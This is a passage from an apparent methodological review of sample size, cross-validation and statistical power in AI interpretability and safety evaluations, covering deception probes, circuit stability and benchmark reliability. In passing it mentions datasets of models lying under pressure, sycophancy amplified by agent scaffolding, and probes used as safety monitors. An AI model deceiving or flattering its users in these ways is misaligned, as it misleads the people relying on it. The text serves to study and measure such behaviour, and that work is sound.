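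The 0.8% also comes from only four models, and the figure varies between model families. When Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models (from the Allen Institute for AI), the model's share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, with coefficients of 0.067 and 0.263. On OLMo-2, 83% of the pairs gave a positive correlation, so a researcher who picked one pair would usually have found the same sign as the majority. In both families, the interaction between model and framing still had a larger share than the model alone.

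Critics could also object that Noël designed the framings, and that a more varied set will produce more variance. Noël replies that the correlations reported by both earlier groups lie within the range of the 36. This is a weak defence, because that range, from −0.99 to +0.94, covers about 96% of the possible range. The framings that Noël prints in full are a better defence, since they read like ones a researcher might easily have written. The size of the framing component still depends on this particular set.

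Noël's claim is about the measurement, and he leaves open whether models represent that they are being evaluated.

### Other probes, circuits and benchmarks

Natarajan and colleagues varied four choices across 2,000 deception probes trained on Gemma 2 9B. Instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts used for training 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, instructions explained 71.0%.

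These percentages don't show whether instructions matter more than test items, because the team scored every probe on the same 150 answers and did not include test items among the four factors. The team's 57 pairs of instructions included seven controls about behaviours that are not deceptive, such as joking. If any of these controls were in the analysis, they probably raised the share for instructions.

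The choice of training instructions had a large effect. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, and choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised this to 0.797. The instructions were chosen using the test results, so the gain includes a selection effect. A fairer test used 16 generated datasets, each for one type of deception. The probe intended for each type beat the standard one on 12 of them. Forty dialogues about one type of lie are therefore a poor basis for a claim about deception in general.

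Evidence from circuits is more mixed. Méloux and colleagues resampled their data 100 times with the bootstrap, searched for the circuit again each time, and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections each with about 72 in common. The average overlap was higher when they instead paraphrased the prompts (0.799) or generated new datasets (0.790).

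This appears to count against the view that prompts matter more than examples, though the averages aren't strictly comparable because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for one of its three tasks. Paraphrasing is also a milder change than Noël's, which described a different situation to the model. Choices about the analysis could matter more than either prompts or examples. In one Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

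Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, separated noise in the test items from differences between versions of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, for instance by making an active sentence passive. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and another 200 to test it. They measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces. To estimate the noise, they redrew the 200 test prompts twice, recorded the difference in faithfulness, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor was the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. Its median was 5.6 percentage points, and it ranged from 1.3 to 21.9.

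They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task, and counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the noise floor. Across 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in seven. In one task, a model reads a list of boxes and must recall what one of them contains. A circuit found with questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This 66-point drop is about three times the largest noise floor. For most variants, 200 prompts were enough to measure faithfulness fairly precisely, but more prompts about the first box would not have revealed the drop.

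Counting all 136 pairs separately also overstates the sample size. The task with the boxes supplied 101 of them, so the overall result mostly describes that task. Only 28% of those 101 pairs transferred both ways, compared with 43% of the other 35.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory to models' behaviour on four safety benchmarks, using four scaffolds, the software that organizes a model's prompts and steps as it works. For the five models with complete results, the reliability coefficient was 0.251. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the variance, so the safest model on one benchmark was often not the safest on another. Using eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks is predicted to raise the coefficient to 0.51. But the 95% interval for 0.251 runs from 0 to 0.879, so the measurement could be anywhere from worthless to good.

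Counting models or benchmarks instead of items leaves the small-sample problem in place and can make it worse, because most studies have far fewer models than items. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) checks for this by simulating studies of the same size in which five ways of measuring a model's preferences all reflect the same underlying preferences. Any disagreement between the methods in these simulations shows how much disagreement can arise from noise alone.

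Prompts do not always matter much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares a basic prompt with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents. Prompts, including their interactions with models, accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources. Researchers can't know in advance which facet will dominate, so they have to vary several and measure the results.

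### Examples that are not independent

Many examples may come from only a few sources. In 2025, a neuroscience researcher working on interpretability had a small reasoning model answer 50 questions and recorded its activations at one layer for every token, which produced more than 10,000 examples. The researcher then trained a logistic regression classifier to identify which of the 50 answers each token came from. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the classifier was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

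A classifier that predicts from a single token whether the model's final answer is correct could score very well without detecting anything about correctness if cross-validation assigns tokens to folds at random. All the tokens in one answer have the same label, and the classifier trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. It could identify which answer a test token came from and output the label it learned for that answer.

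Grouped cross-validation fixes this by keeping all the tokens from one answer in the same fold. With 50 answers and five folds, the classifier trains on 40 answers and is scored on the other ten. It may still learn the peculiarities of the training answers, but this no longer inflates its score. A simpler option is to keep only one token from each answer. Either way, the study has 50 independent examples, not 10,000.

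How to group the data depends on the claim. Suppose the team's 120 dialogues came from 12 scenarios, with ten dialogues each. A random split would put dialogues from the same scenario in both the training and test sets, so the score would show little about new scenarios. The team could instead train on six scenarios, tune on two and test on the remaining four, which would still leave 40 test dialogues. If the probe got 10, 9, 9 and 6 right in the four test scenarios, its accuracy would again be 85%. The standard deviation of the four scenario scores would be 17 points, so the standard error would be 17/√4, or about 9 points. With only four values, a 95% *t* interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 57% to beyond 100%. The Wilson interval, which treated the 40 dialogues as independent, was 71% to 93%.

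Often the effective sample size is somewhere between the number of items and the number of groups. For an average score from *n* items in groups of *m*, it is approximately

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between items from the same group. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 700 episodes in 14 scenarios, or 50 per scenario on average. If episodes from the same scenario were no more alike than any others, ρ would be 0 and the effective size would be 700. If they were identical, it would be 14. With a ρ of 0.2, it would be about 65, and even unlimited episodes in the same scenarios would only raise it to 70.

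### When a few examples are enough

Some of Noël's results seem to support using very small datasets. A direction calculated from a single item had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set, where 1 means the directions are identical. A researcher might reasonably question the need to collect 400 items to build a direction.

One item was enough because Noël used identical task text with both framings. Subtracting the activations removed most of what was particular to the task and left the difference between the framings, which was nearly the same for every item. Manek's items vary in wording, and a direction from one item had a similarity of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set.

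Even in Noël's construction, the single item recovers the direction for only one pair of framings. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Another thousand items would not bring them closer together. A team that gets stable results from a few items should probably put the effort it saves into testing more framings.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports a similar pattern in training data. Checkervarty trained probes to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions, and tested them on 14 kinds of conversation. The median number of training examples that gave a probe half of its eventual improvement (the half-gain size) was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

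Instruction-following was only slightly harder to learn than the other two concepts when the training and test examples were of the same kind, with a half-gain size of about 11 compared with 7. The concepts differed more in how well their probes transferred to other kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind of artificial high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following. With real conversations, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Examples of a single kind could therefore support a fairly broad claim about high-stakes situations, but not about instruction-following.

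The concept and the kind of conversation together explained 42% to 45% of the variance in half-gain size. The model that wrote the training data, the model that the probe read and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. The small effect of prompt detail doesn't contradict Noël, because Checkervarty's prompts were instructions for a language model to write training examples, and the outcome was the amount of data needed, not the score.

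### What to count

The right unit to count depends on the claim. If the team tests its probe on 40 dialogues from four new scenarios, as in the grouped example, those dialogues provide much more evidence for some conclusions than for others.

| Claim | What to count | Number tested |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works on new dialogues from these scenarios | Dialogues | 40 |
| The probe works in new scenarios | Scenarios | 4 |
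| Probes trained with other instructions work equally well | Sets of instructions | 1 |
| Probes of this type work on other language models | Models | 1 |

A developer who wants to monitor one model with one finished probe can ignore the last two rows. Natarajan and colleagues take a similar approach, advising organizations to decide which kind of deception worries them and test a suitable probe on matching scenarios. An ordinary interval over items may be right for such a narrow claim if the items resemble the inputs the probe will receive in use.

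Models are the hardest unit to count. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no clear principle for deciding whether a sample of language models is representative. He examined four sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, with nine seeds for each size, looking for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that focus on the preceding token. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95% of the variance in how strongly they focused on that token over the course of training. Their positions inside the networks varied much more, so a single model would have been a much better guide to when the heads appear than to where. Since all the models shared a design and training data, the result may not extend to models from other developers.

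Adding more models can also mislead if the new ones differ in something other than the property being compared. Noël calculated how reliably one pair of framings could compare model families, and got a coefficient of 0.00002 with three families. Adding a fourth, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640. Noël did not accept the higher figure as a measure of reliability, because every SmolLM2 model has fewer than 2 billion parameters and the apparent difference between families could have been a difference in size.

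## Whether a different split would change the conclusion

The team can try other splits with the 120 dialogues it already has, whereas testing the probe in new scenarios or on other models takes new data. The team used a random seed to assign 60 dialogues to training the probe, 20 to choosing its layer and 40 to testing it, and another seed would have produced a different split. Suppose the probe would get 102 of the 120 dialogues right (85%) whichever ones it was trained on. The number right in a random 40 would still have a standard deviation of about 1.9 dialogues, or 4.6 percentage points, so a score of 80% or 90% on another split would not be surprising.

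### Two reasons for a score to change

A new split changes both the test set, which introduces evaluation noise, and the probe, which introduces training instability. To measure evaluation noise alone, researchers can score one trained probe on many test sets. To measure training instability with almost no evaluation noise, they can train many probes on different dialogues and score them all on one very large test set.

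In tiny studies, evaluation noise is usually larger than training instability. Suppose that probes trained on different dialogues have a true accuracy of 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten test items, evaluation noise has a standard deviation of √(0.77 × 0.23/10), or 13.3 points, and the combined standard deviation is √(13.3² + 5²), or 14.2 points. With 1,000 test items, evaluation noise falls to 1.3 points and the total to 5.2, nearly all of it from training instability.

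Many teams retrain on one fixed split with several seeds and average the scores. Eve and colleagues show that this helps less than people expect, because it only averages out the noise that depends on which test items a particular run happens to get wrong. It doesn't reduce the noise from test items being easy or hard for any model trained on that split. In their simulations with 100 training examples, the part that retraining averages out was 55% of the evaluation noise for a small neural network and zero for ridge regression, a linear method that gives the same answer every time. They also compared 20 runs on one fixed split with 20 runs on new splits, using the same amount of computing. The average score from new splits had a standard deviation 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller.

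### The variance of an average over splits

In repeated cross-validation, researchers draw a new random split many times, train and test on each one, and average the scores. The scores are not independent, because they all come from the same examples. If σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, the variance of the average over *K* splits is

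σ²/*K* + τ(*K* − 1)/*K*.

As *K* grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches τ, which more splits can't remove. Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* approximates τ/σ² by the share of examples in the test set. The approximation would be exact if the result on each item didn't depend on which examples the model was trained on.

Researchers can't observe σ² directly, only *s*², the variance among the *K* scores they obtained. Because the scores move together, *s*² is too small by τ on average. Allowing for this gives the corrected variance of the average,

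*s*² × (1/*K* + *n*(test)/*n*(train)).

Suppose researchers split 50 examples 40/10 at random 20 times, and the scores average 77% with a standard deviation of 12 points. If they treat the 20 scores as independent, the standard error is 12/√20, or 2.7 points. The corrected standard error is 12 × √(1/20 + 10/40), or 6.6 points. With the usual *t* multiplier for 20 scores, the naive 95% interval runs from 71% to 83% and the corrected one from 63% to 91%.

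| Splits | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | 6.0 points |

With the naive formula, anyone could make a result look as precise as they liked by running more splits. The corrected formula levels off at 6.0 points, the standard error of a single test on all 50 examples, √(0.77 × 0.23/50), because additional splits only retest the same 50 examples.

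The correction can easily change whether one method seems better than another. If a probe beat its baseline by ten points on average, and this lead had the same standard deviation of 12 points across splits, the lead would be 3.7 standard errors from zero without the correction but only 1.5 with it.

### How much repeated splitting helps

By Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, 20 splits with a fifth of the data held out reduce evaluation noise as much as a single test set about 4.2 times as large, and an unlimited number of splits would match one five times as large. Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting often does better. In their main experiments on real data, 20 splits matched a test set up to about 11 times as large. To measure this, they needed the true accuracy of every model they trained, so they drew small study sets from very large collections and used most of the remaining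 data, such as 600,000 Yelp reviews, to estimate accuracy almost exactly.

The gain can exceed five because the approximation assumes that every trained model gets the same items wrong. Unstable methods make different errors each time, so testing an item again with a new model provides some new information. The gain is roughly

*K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ω],

where ω is the share of examples held out multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on items that neither was trained on. With a fifth held out and a correlation of 1, ω is 0.2 and 20 splits give the gain of 4.2. With a correlation of 0.25, ω is 0.05 and the gain is about 10. Eve and colleagues suggest calculating ω after three to five splits to decide whether more are worth the computing time. This works for accuracy but not for AUROC, which scores pairs of examples, not single ones.

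A team with a linear probe would probably see a gain of less than 11. Ridge regression, the closest method in the simulations, had a gain of 4.1 after 20 splits. Gains were also low with only five to ten training examples, between 2.2 and 4.0 for every method, because each item tested in one split has a large influence on the models trained in others. But in an experiment with real tissue scans, where each study had 30 images and each test only six, 20 splits were worth between 8 and 21 times the test data. Those estimates are imprecise, and the models were neural networks.

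These gains also don't account for training instability. If the 50 examples happen to be unrepresentative, all 20 probes will learn from much the same unrepresentative data, so a team that divided its standard error by √11 would overstate its precision.

Repeated splitting is better at identifying which of two methods is more accurate than at showing that the difference is statistically significant. Eve and colleagues compared image classifiers on the tissue scans, repeating each study 50 times with new data. DenseNet was truly more accurate than WideResNet at every size. The table shows how often DenseNet came out ahead and how often the difference was significant in a test with the corrected variance.

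| Images in the study | True gap | Right order, one split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.4 points | 44% | 74% | 0% |
| 300 | 2.5 points | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| 800 | 4.0 points | 76% | 100% | 32% |

With 30 images, a single split was no better than a coin toss at giving the right order, partly because ties counted as failures and six-image test sets often produce ties. With 300 images, 20 splits gave the right order almost every time, yet the corrected significance test never confirmed that order. More splits wouldn't help much, because the corrected standard error soon stops shrinking as splits are added.

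A single split can also rank two models in the wrong order most of the time. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews. BERT was slightly better on average, but a single split ranked it first in only 24% of runs, because XLM-RoBERTa usually scored a little higher and a single split seldom included one of its occasional failures to learn. Averaging 20 splits ranked BERT first in 56% of runs. For a safety monitor, such failures may matter more than a small advantage on most splits.

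Even corrected intervals may be too narrow. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, withheld half of each of about 1,800 datasets, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the 95% interval contained the score on the withheld half. Naive intervals did so 55% of the time, and Nadeau and Bengio's corrected intervals about 76%. This test understates coverage because the score on the withheld half is itself an estimate. If the two halves are equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval would contain that score only about 83% of the time. The naive intervals are clearly too narrow, but the corrected ones may be only slightly so.

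### The one probe that will be deployed

An average over 20 splits describes 20 probes, but the team will deploy only one. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured how different such models can be by training a classifier ten times on random redraws of the training set for each of nine chemistry datasets. Two of these classifiers typically differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test items.

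The accuracies stay close because the disagreements mostly cancel. With only two classes, one classifier must be right whenever the two disagree. Two versions of the team's probe could each get 34 of 40 dialogues right and still disagree on six, with each version right on three of them. The average score would fairly describe both, but it wouldn't show which dialogues either one would miss.

Linear probes trained on different splits may well disagree less than the neural networks Prastalo and Jablonka used. Any two of their redraws had only about 40% of the training set in common, whereas two random sets of 40 from 50 examples share about 32, or 80%. They also found that training five models on different redraws and averaging the predictions, which takes fairly little extra compute, cut disagreement by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy.

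The team can hold some dialogues out of training and test the final probe on them, which measures that probe directly but gives a wide interval from a single split. Or it can estimate performance by repeated splitting and then train the final probe on all the dialogues. That estimate is more precise, but it describes probes trained in the same way on slightly less data. Neither option adds new dialogues, and if the dialogues come in groups, every split has to keep each group together.

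### Standard splits and random splits

Researchers working on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, had long used the same split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, with sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for tuning and 22 to 24 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, re-ran nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best result on this split. They replicated the results on the standard split, but some rankings did not reliably reappear when they split the articles at random. They recommended comparing systems on random splits.

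Søgaard and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that random splits make systems look better than they will be on new data. Across several language tasks, random splits gave the worst estimates of error on new samples, and standard splits were only slightly better. They advised researchers to collect more varied test data or, failing that, to use adversarial splits, which deliberately make the test examples unlike the training ones. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) describes a later speech recognition study that favored random splits over adversarial ones, and attributes the lack of consensus to experiments with too few languages, datasets, splits and models.

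The two sides were largely answering different questions. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know whether a ranking depended on one arbitrary division of the data, and random splits are the right way to find out. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how well a system would do on text from elsewhere, which can't be learned by reshuffling the same articles. With twenty random splits of its 120 dialogues, the team could test whether its ten-point lead was an accident of the first split, but not whether the lead would hold for other kinds of dialogue.

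### Different prompts, different results

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of a few prompts can matter. Researchers who find a useful direction in one model, such as one that makes it refuse requests, normally have to repeat the search in the next model. Armstrong's team instead carried directions between 11 models, using linear maps that translate one model's activations into another's. They measured recovery, which is the imported direction's effect as a share of the effect of the model's own direction. They first fitted the maps on 5,400 ordinary questions, then tried adding a few prompts of the kind the direction was meant for.

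The main experiments used five seeds. Each seed drew new prompts for building the directions and fitting the maps, but the evaluation prompts stayed the same, so differences between seeds came from the training prompts. One of the directions identified correct answers to multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. When the prompts used to fit the maps included ten ARC questions in this format, average recovery ranged from 14% to 65% across seeds. With 200 questions, it ranged from 84% to 95%.

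Each of those averages covers 90 pairs of models, but the averages still varied widely between seeds. For a typical pair, recovery had a standard deviation of 28 points across seeds. If the pairs had varied independently, the averages would have had a standard deviation of only about 3 points (28/√90). Recovery evidently rose and fell together across pairs, presumably because all pairs with the same seed used the same ten questions. A researcher with one seed and 90 pairs could have reported either 14% or 65%, with a standard error that looked small.

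The refusal direction was much less sensitive. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added, average recovery was 102%, so the imported direction worked slightly better on average than the model's own. The averages for the five seeds ranged from 99% to 108%. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of the 500 runs, but only 44% in the worst run. Six of the eight weakest runs involved Llama-3.2-1B, whose own refusal direction had a fairly small effect, so a modest shortfall looked large as a percentage. Because the 500 runs cover 100 pairs of models but only five draws of prompts, they are good evidence that 16 prompts of each kind can work for many pairs, but weaker evidence that almost any 16 would work.

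Armstrong and colleagues also report a mistake that would be easy to repeat. In their first run, they took the first few prompts on the list instead of drawing them at random. For a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews, this meant the small sets contained only positive ones. As they added reviews, the results for that seed did not improve steadily, unlike those for the other seeds. If half the reviews on a list are positive, ten drawn at random will all be positive only about once in a thousand draws. The mistake doesn't explain the range from 14% to 65%, because the first run's average, worked out from the averages with and without that run, was roughly 39%, near the middle of the range.

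Random draws can be lopsided too. If half of 50 dialogues are deceptive, a random ten will contain at least seven of one kind about 29% of the time. A probe that labels everything honest would score 70% on a test set with seven honest dialogues out of ten. Stratified splitting prevents this by giving each part the same share of each class. In Eve and colleagues' experiments, it made little difference to three image classifiers that had learned the task, but it halved the variance of the single-split accuracy of a fourth that often failed to learn it. Stratifying takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason not to do it.

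### The best of several

If researchers try several splits or prompts and report the best result, instead of leaving the choice to chance, the reported score is biased upward. Suppose ten methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5.6 points, the figure for a probe with 85% accuracy on 40 items. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should overstate the method's accuracy by 1.54 × 5.6, or about 9 points. (An exact calculation for 40 items gives about 8, because no score can exceed 100%.) For the best of two methods, the bias is about 3 points.

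Suppose the team had tried ten probes, each with a true accuracy of 75%, equal to the baseline's score. The best of the ten would get about 34 of the 40 dialogues right on average, the same score as the team's probe. A reader who sees only the winning probe can't tell whether it is really better than the baseline or was just the luckiest of ten.

The bias is smaller when the methods make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the expected bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce a 9-point bias to about 6 points. Ten probes that differ only in a minor setting may produce little more bias than a single probe.

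Roth measured such effects on 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores, instead of picking one at random, raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average. In samples of 50 rows, the gain was 0.115. Some of the gain is real, since some configurations are better than others, and a gain of 0.035 remained even with 100,000 rows. But Roth estimates that about 95% of the gain at 50 rows is noise.

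Roth also gives two very different figures for how much reporting the best of ten seeds raises the AUROC, and never explains the gap. In one experiment, the average gain was 0.045. In another, it was 0.016 for random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees, and zero for logistic regression. The seed in the second experiment must have controlled only the random choices made in training, because a new split would have changed the logistic regression's score. In the first experiment, the seed may also have redrawn the split, which would add evaluation noise and could explain the larger gain, though Roth doesn't say that it did. Differences in the algorithms tested might also contribute. For now, 0.016 is the safer estimate of how much a lucky training seed raises a random forest's AUROC, and 0.045 may include the effect of a lucky split.

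The difference matters for linear probes because, as with logistic regression in Roth's second experiment, researchers can't pick a lucky training seed but can still pick a lucky split. The scores from different splits of the team's 120 dialogues had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the best of ten splits would be expected to show about 92% instead of 85%. Reporting the average of the ten would take no more work and would remove this bias.

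### Layers, thresholds and nested validation

The team chose its layer using 20 validation dialogues that it did not use for testing, so this choice did not inflate the 85%. But 20 dialogues are too few to choose a layer reliably. If one layer had a true accuracy of 85% and another 75%, and their errors were independent, the worse layer would score higher on 20 dialogues about 16% of the time and tie another 12%. The winner's validation score would also tend to overstate its accuracy. If ten layers all had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them would average about 93%.

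Thresholds have the same problem. If ten of the 20 validation answers are honest and the team sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring honest answer, the expected false-positive rate is 1 in 11, or 9%, compared with 1 in 21 for a threshold set the same way on 20 honest answers. Choosing the threshold on the test set would be worse, because even a probe that gave random scores would average about 59% accuracy on 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers if someone picked the best threshold afterwards. Arawjo's experiment with customer-support tickets showed that prompts are no easier to choose.

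Nested validation lets researchers make these choices with more data and still get an unbiased score. Roth cites 2006 work by Varma and Simon showing that this requires nested validation when researchers choose between models. The team would divide its 120 dialogues into five parts of 24 and set one part aside. It would compare the layers by an inner round of cross-validation on the other 96, pick the best layer, and train a probe there on all 96. It would then score the probe on the 24 it had set aside. After repeating this for each part, the team would have tested every dialogue once, always with a probe whose layer it had chosen without that dialogue.

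If the model has 32 layers and the inner round uses three parts, this takes 97 fits for each outer part, or 485 in total. Fine-tuning a large model that many times would be infeasible, but a logistic regression on stored activations takes very little time, so the team could repeat the whole procedure with new splits.

The five rounds may pick five different layers, so their average describes the procedure as a whole, including the variation in its choices, rather than a probe at any particular layer. In a simulation by Eve and colleagues, such variation made repeated splitting more useful, because different settings led to different errors, which partly averaged out. For a small neural network, using 20 splits was equivalent to having 6.8 times as much test data when the settings were fixed, and 14.2 times as much when an inner search chose them separately for each split. For a method based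 on decision trees, where the search nearly always chose the same settings, the gain hardly changed.

Nested validation only covers choices that the code makes inside the loop. If the researchers look at the outer average, decide to read activations from a different token and run everything again, they have used the outer parts to choose. After ten such changes, they are again reporting the best of ten results. They can avoid this by fixing their choices in advance, or by setting aside some dialogues that nobody scores until the work is finished.

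## What a null result from a small test set can show

When the team compared its probe with the baseline on 40 dialogues, the exact test gave a *p* of 0.29. If the team reported no significant difference, many readers would conclude that the two methods work equally well. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this one of the most widespread misreadings in science. There may be no meaningful difference, or there may be one that the study was too small or too noisy to detect.

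Safety researchers also report null results when a model does no better than guessing or never misbehaves during a test. In each case, readers need to know how large an effect or how high a failure rate would still be consistent with the data.

### The smallest gap a comparison can detect

Suppose the team had tested each method on a separate set of 40 dialogues, and both were right about half the time. The standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or 11.2 points, and the threshold for significance would be 1.96 standard errors, or 22 points. If the true gap were 22 points, the observed gap would be below that threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable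 effect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 11.2, or about 31 points. With 100 dialogues for each method, it is about 20 points.

Testing both methods on the same items lowers these figures. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a simple formula for paired comparisons,

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 × √(ρ/*n*),

where ρ is the share of items on which the two methods disagree. The variance of the difference on each item is ρ minus the square of the true gap. The formula leaves out the subtraction, so it is slightly cautious.

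| Design | Items | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items, accuracy near 50% | 40 for each method | 31 points |
| Separate items, accuracy near 50% | 100 for each method | 20 points |
| Same items, methods disagree on 20% | 40 | 20 points |
| Same items, methods disagree on 20% | 100 | 13 points |
| Same items, methods disagree on 10% | 100 | 9 points |

The probe and the baseline disagreed on 8 of 40 dialogues, so the disagreement rate ρ was 20%. The study could reliably detect a lead of 20 points, but it would miss a true lead of 10 points about 70% of the time.

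Items that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which method is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about long videos, treats a 3.0-point gain from one technique as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed far fewer answers.

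A low rate of disagreement between two methods doesn't make up for a tiny test set. With 40 items and 10% disagreement, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 14 percentage points, but methods that disagree on 10% of items can't differ by more than 10 points. Even if one method won every disagreement, it would need six wins to reach significance in the exact test, and a set of 40 items would contain six or more disagreements only about 21% of the time.

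Zhuang and colleagues developed their formula for studies of quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision. Such studies often conclude that the smaller model is about as accurate as the original. In a pilot with four models and four benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points on 500 questions. The team had not kept the answers to individual questions, so they assumed a disagreement rate. If the rate is 10%, the minimum detectable effect is 4.0 points, and all 16 changes fall below it. If the rate is 5%, the minimum is 2.8 points, and the largest change exceeds it.

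Zhuang and colleagues stress that an effect smaller than a study's minimum detectable effect is not necessarily zero. The study can still detect such an effect, with a 50% chance if it is 70% as large as the minimum and about a 29% chance if it is half as large.

Repeated sampling can also lower the minimum detectable effect. In one of Miller's examples, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces it from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

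### Scores no better than guessing

A probe or model with a real ability can also score near chance on a small test set. With 40 items, a probe needs a true accuracy of about 72% to have an 80% probability of scoring significantly above 50%. With 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers, it needs a true AUROC of about 0.75 for the same probability of beating chance. On the 92 pairs of TASTE, where several models scored near chance, a model needs a true accuracy of about 65%.

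The same problem arises when researchers look for a trend across a few models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for a ceiling effect with a correlation across six models. The correlation was −0.16 (*p* = 0.77), with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. Detecting a fairly strong correlation of 0.50 with 80% power would take about 29 models. The paper rightly treats the result as inconclusive, not as evidence against the effect, since the interval covers most of the possible range.

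### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose the probe's true lead over the baseline is five points and the standard error is seven. An observed lead must be about 14 points or more to count as significant, so every significant lead is at least 2.7 times the true one. If many teams ran this study, about 11% would get a significant result. Those significant estimates would average about 17 points in size, and around 3% of them would show the baseline ahead.

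Statisticians call a significant result that exaggerates the effect a type M (magnitude) error, and one with the wrong sign a type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example from Gelman and Carlin. In a study with 6% power, significant results exaggerated the effect 9.7 times on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

The exaggeration can also mislead researchers planning the next study. If the team believed in a 17-point lead, it would use the paired formula and plan a follow-up with about 54 dialogues. Detecting the true five-point lead would take about 630. The follow-up would probably miss the lead, and readers might blame the follow-up when the original estimate was at fault.

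*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are common in natural language processing research. Such experiments tend to reach significance only when their estimated effects are large. If journals and conferences mostly publish significant results, the published effects will therefore be too large on average, even if no researcher tries several methods and picks the best.

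### No failures in 40 trials

Now suppose that a team runs a model through 40 scenarios and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%.

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. It gives 7.5% for 40 trials, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. (The earlier table of perfect scores implies about 9% for 40 trials because its intervals allow a 2.5% error at each end.)

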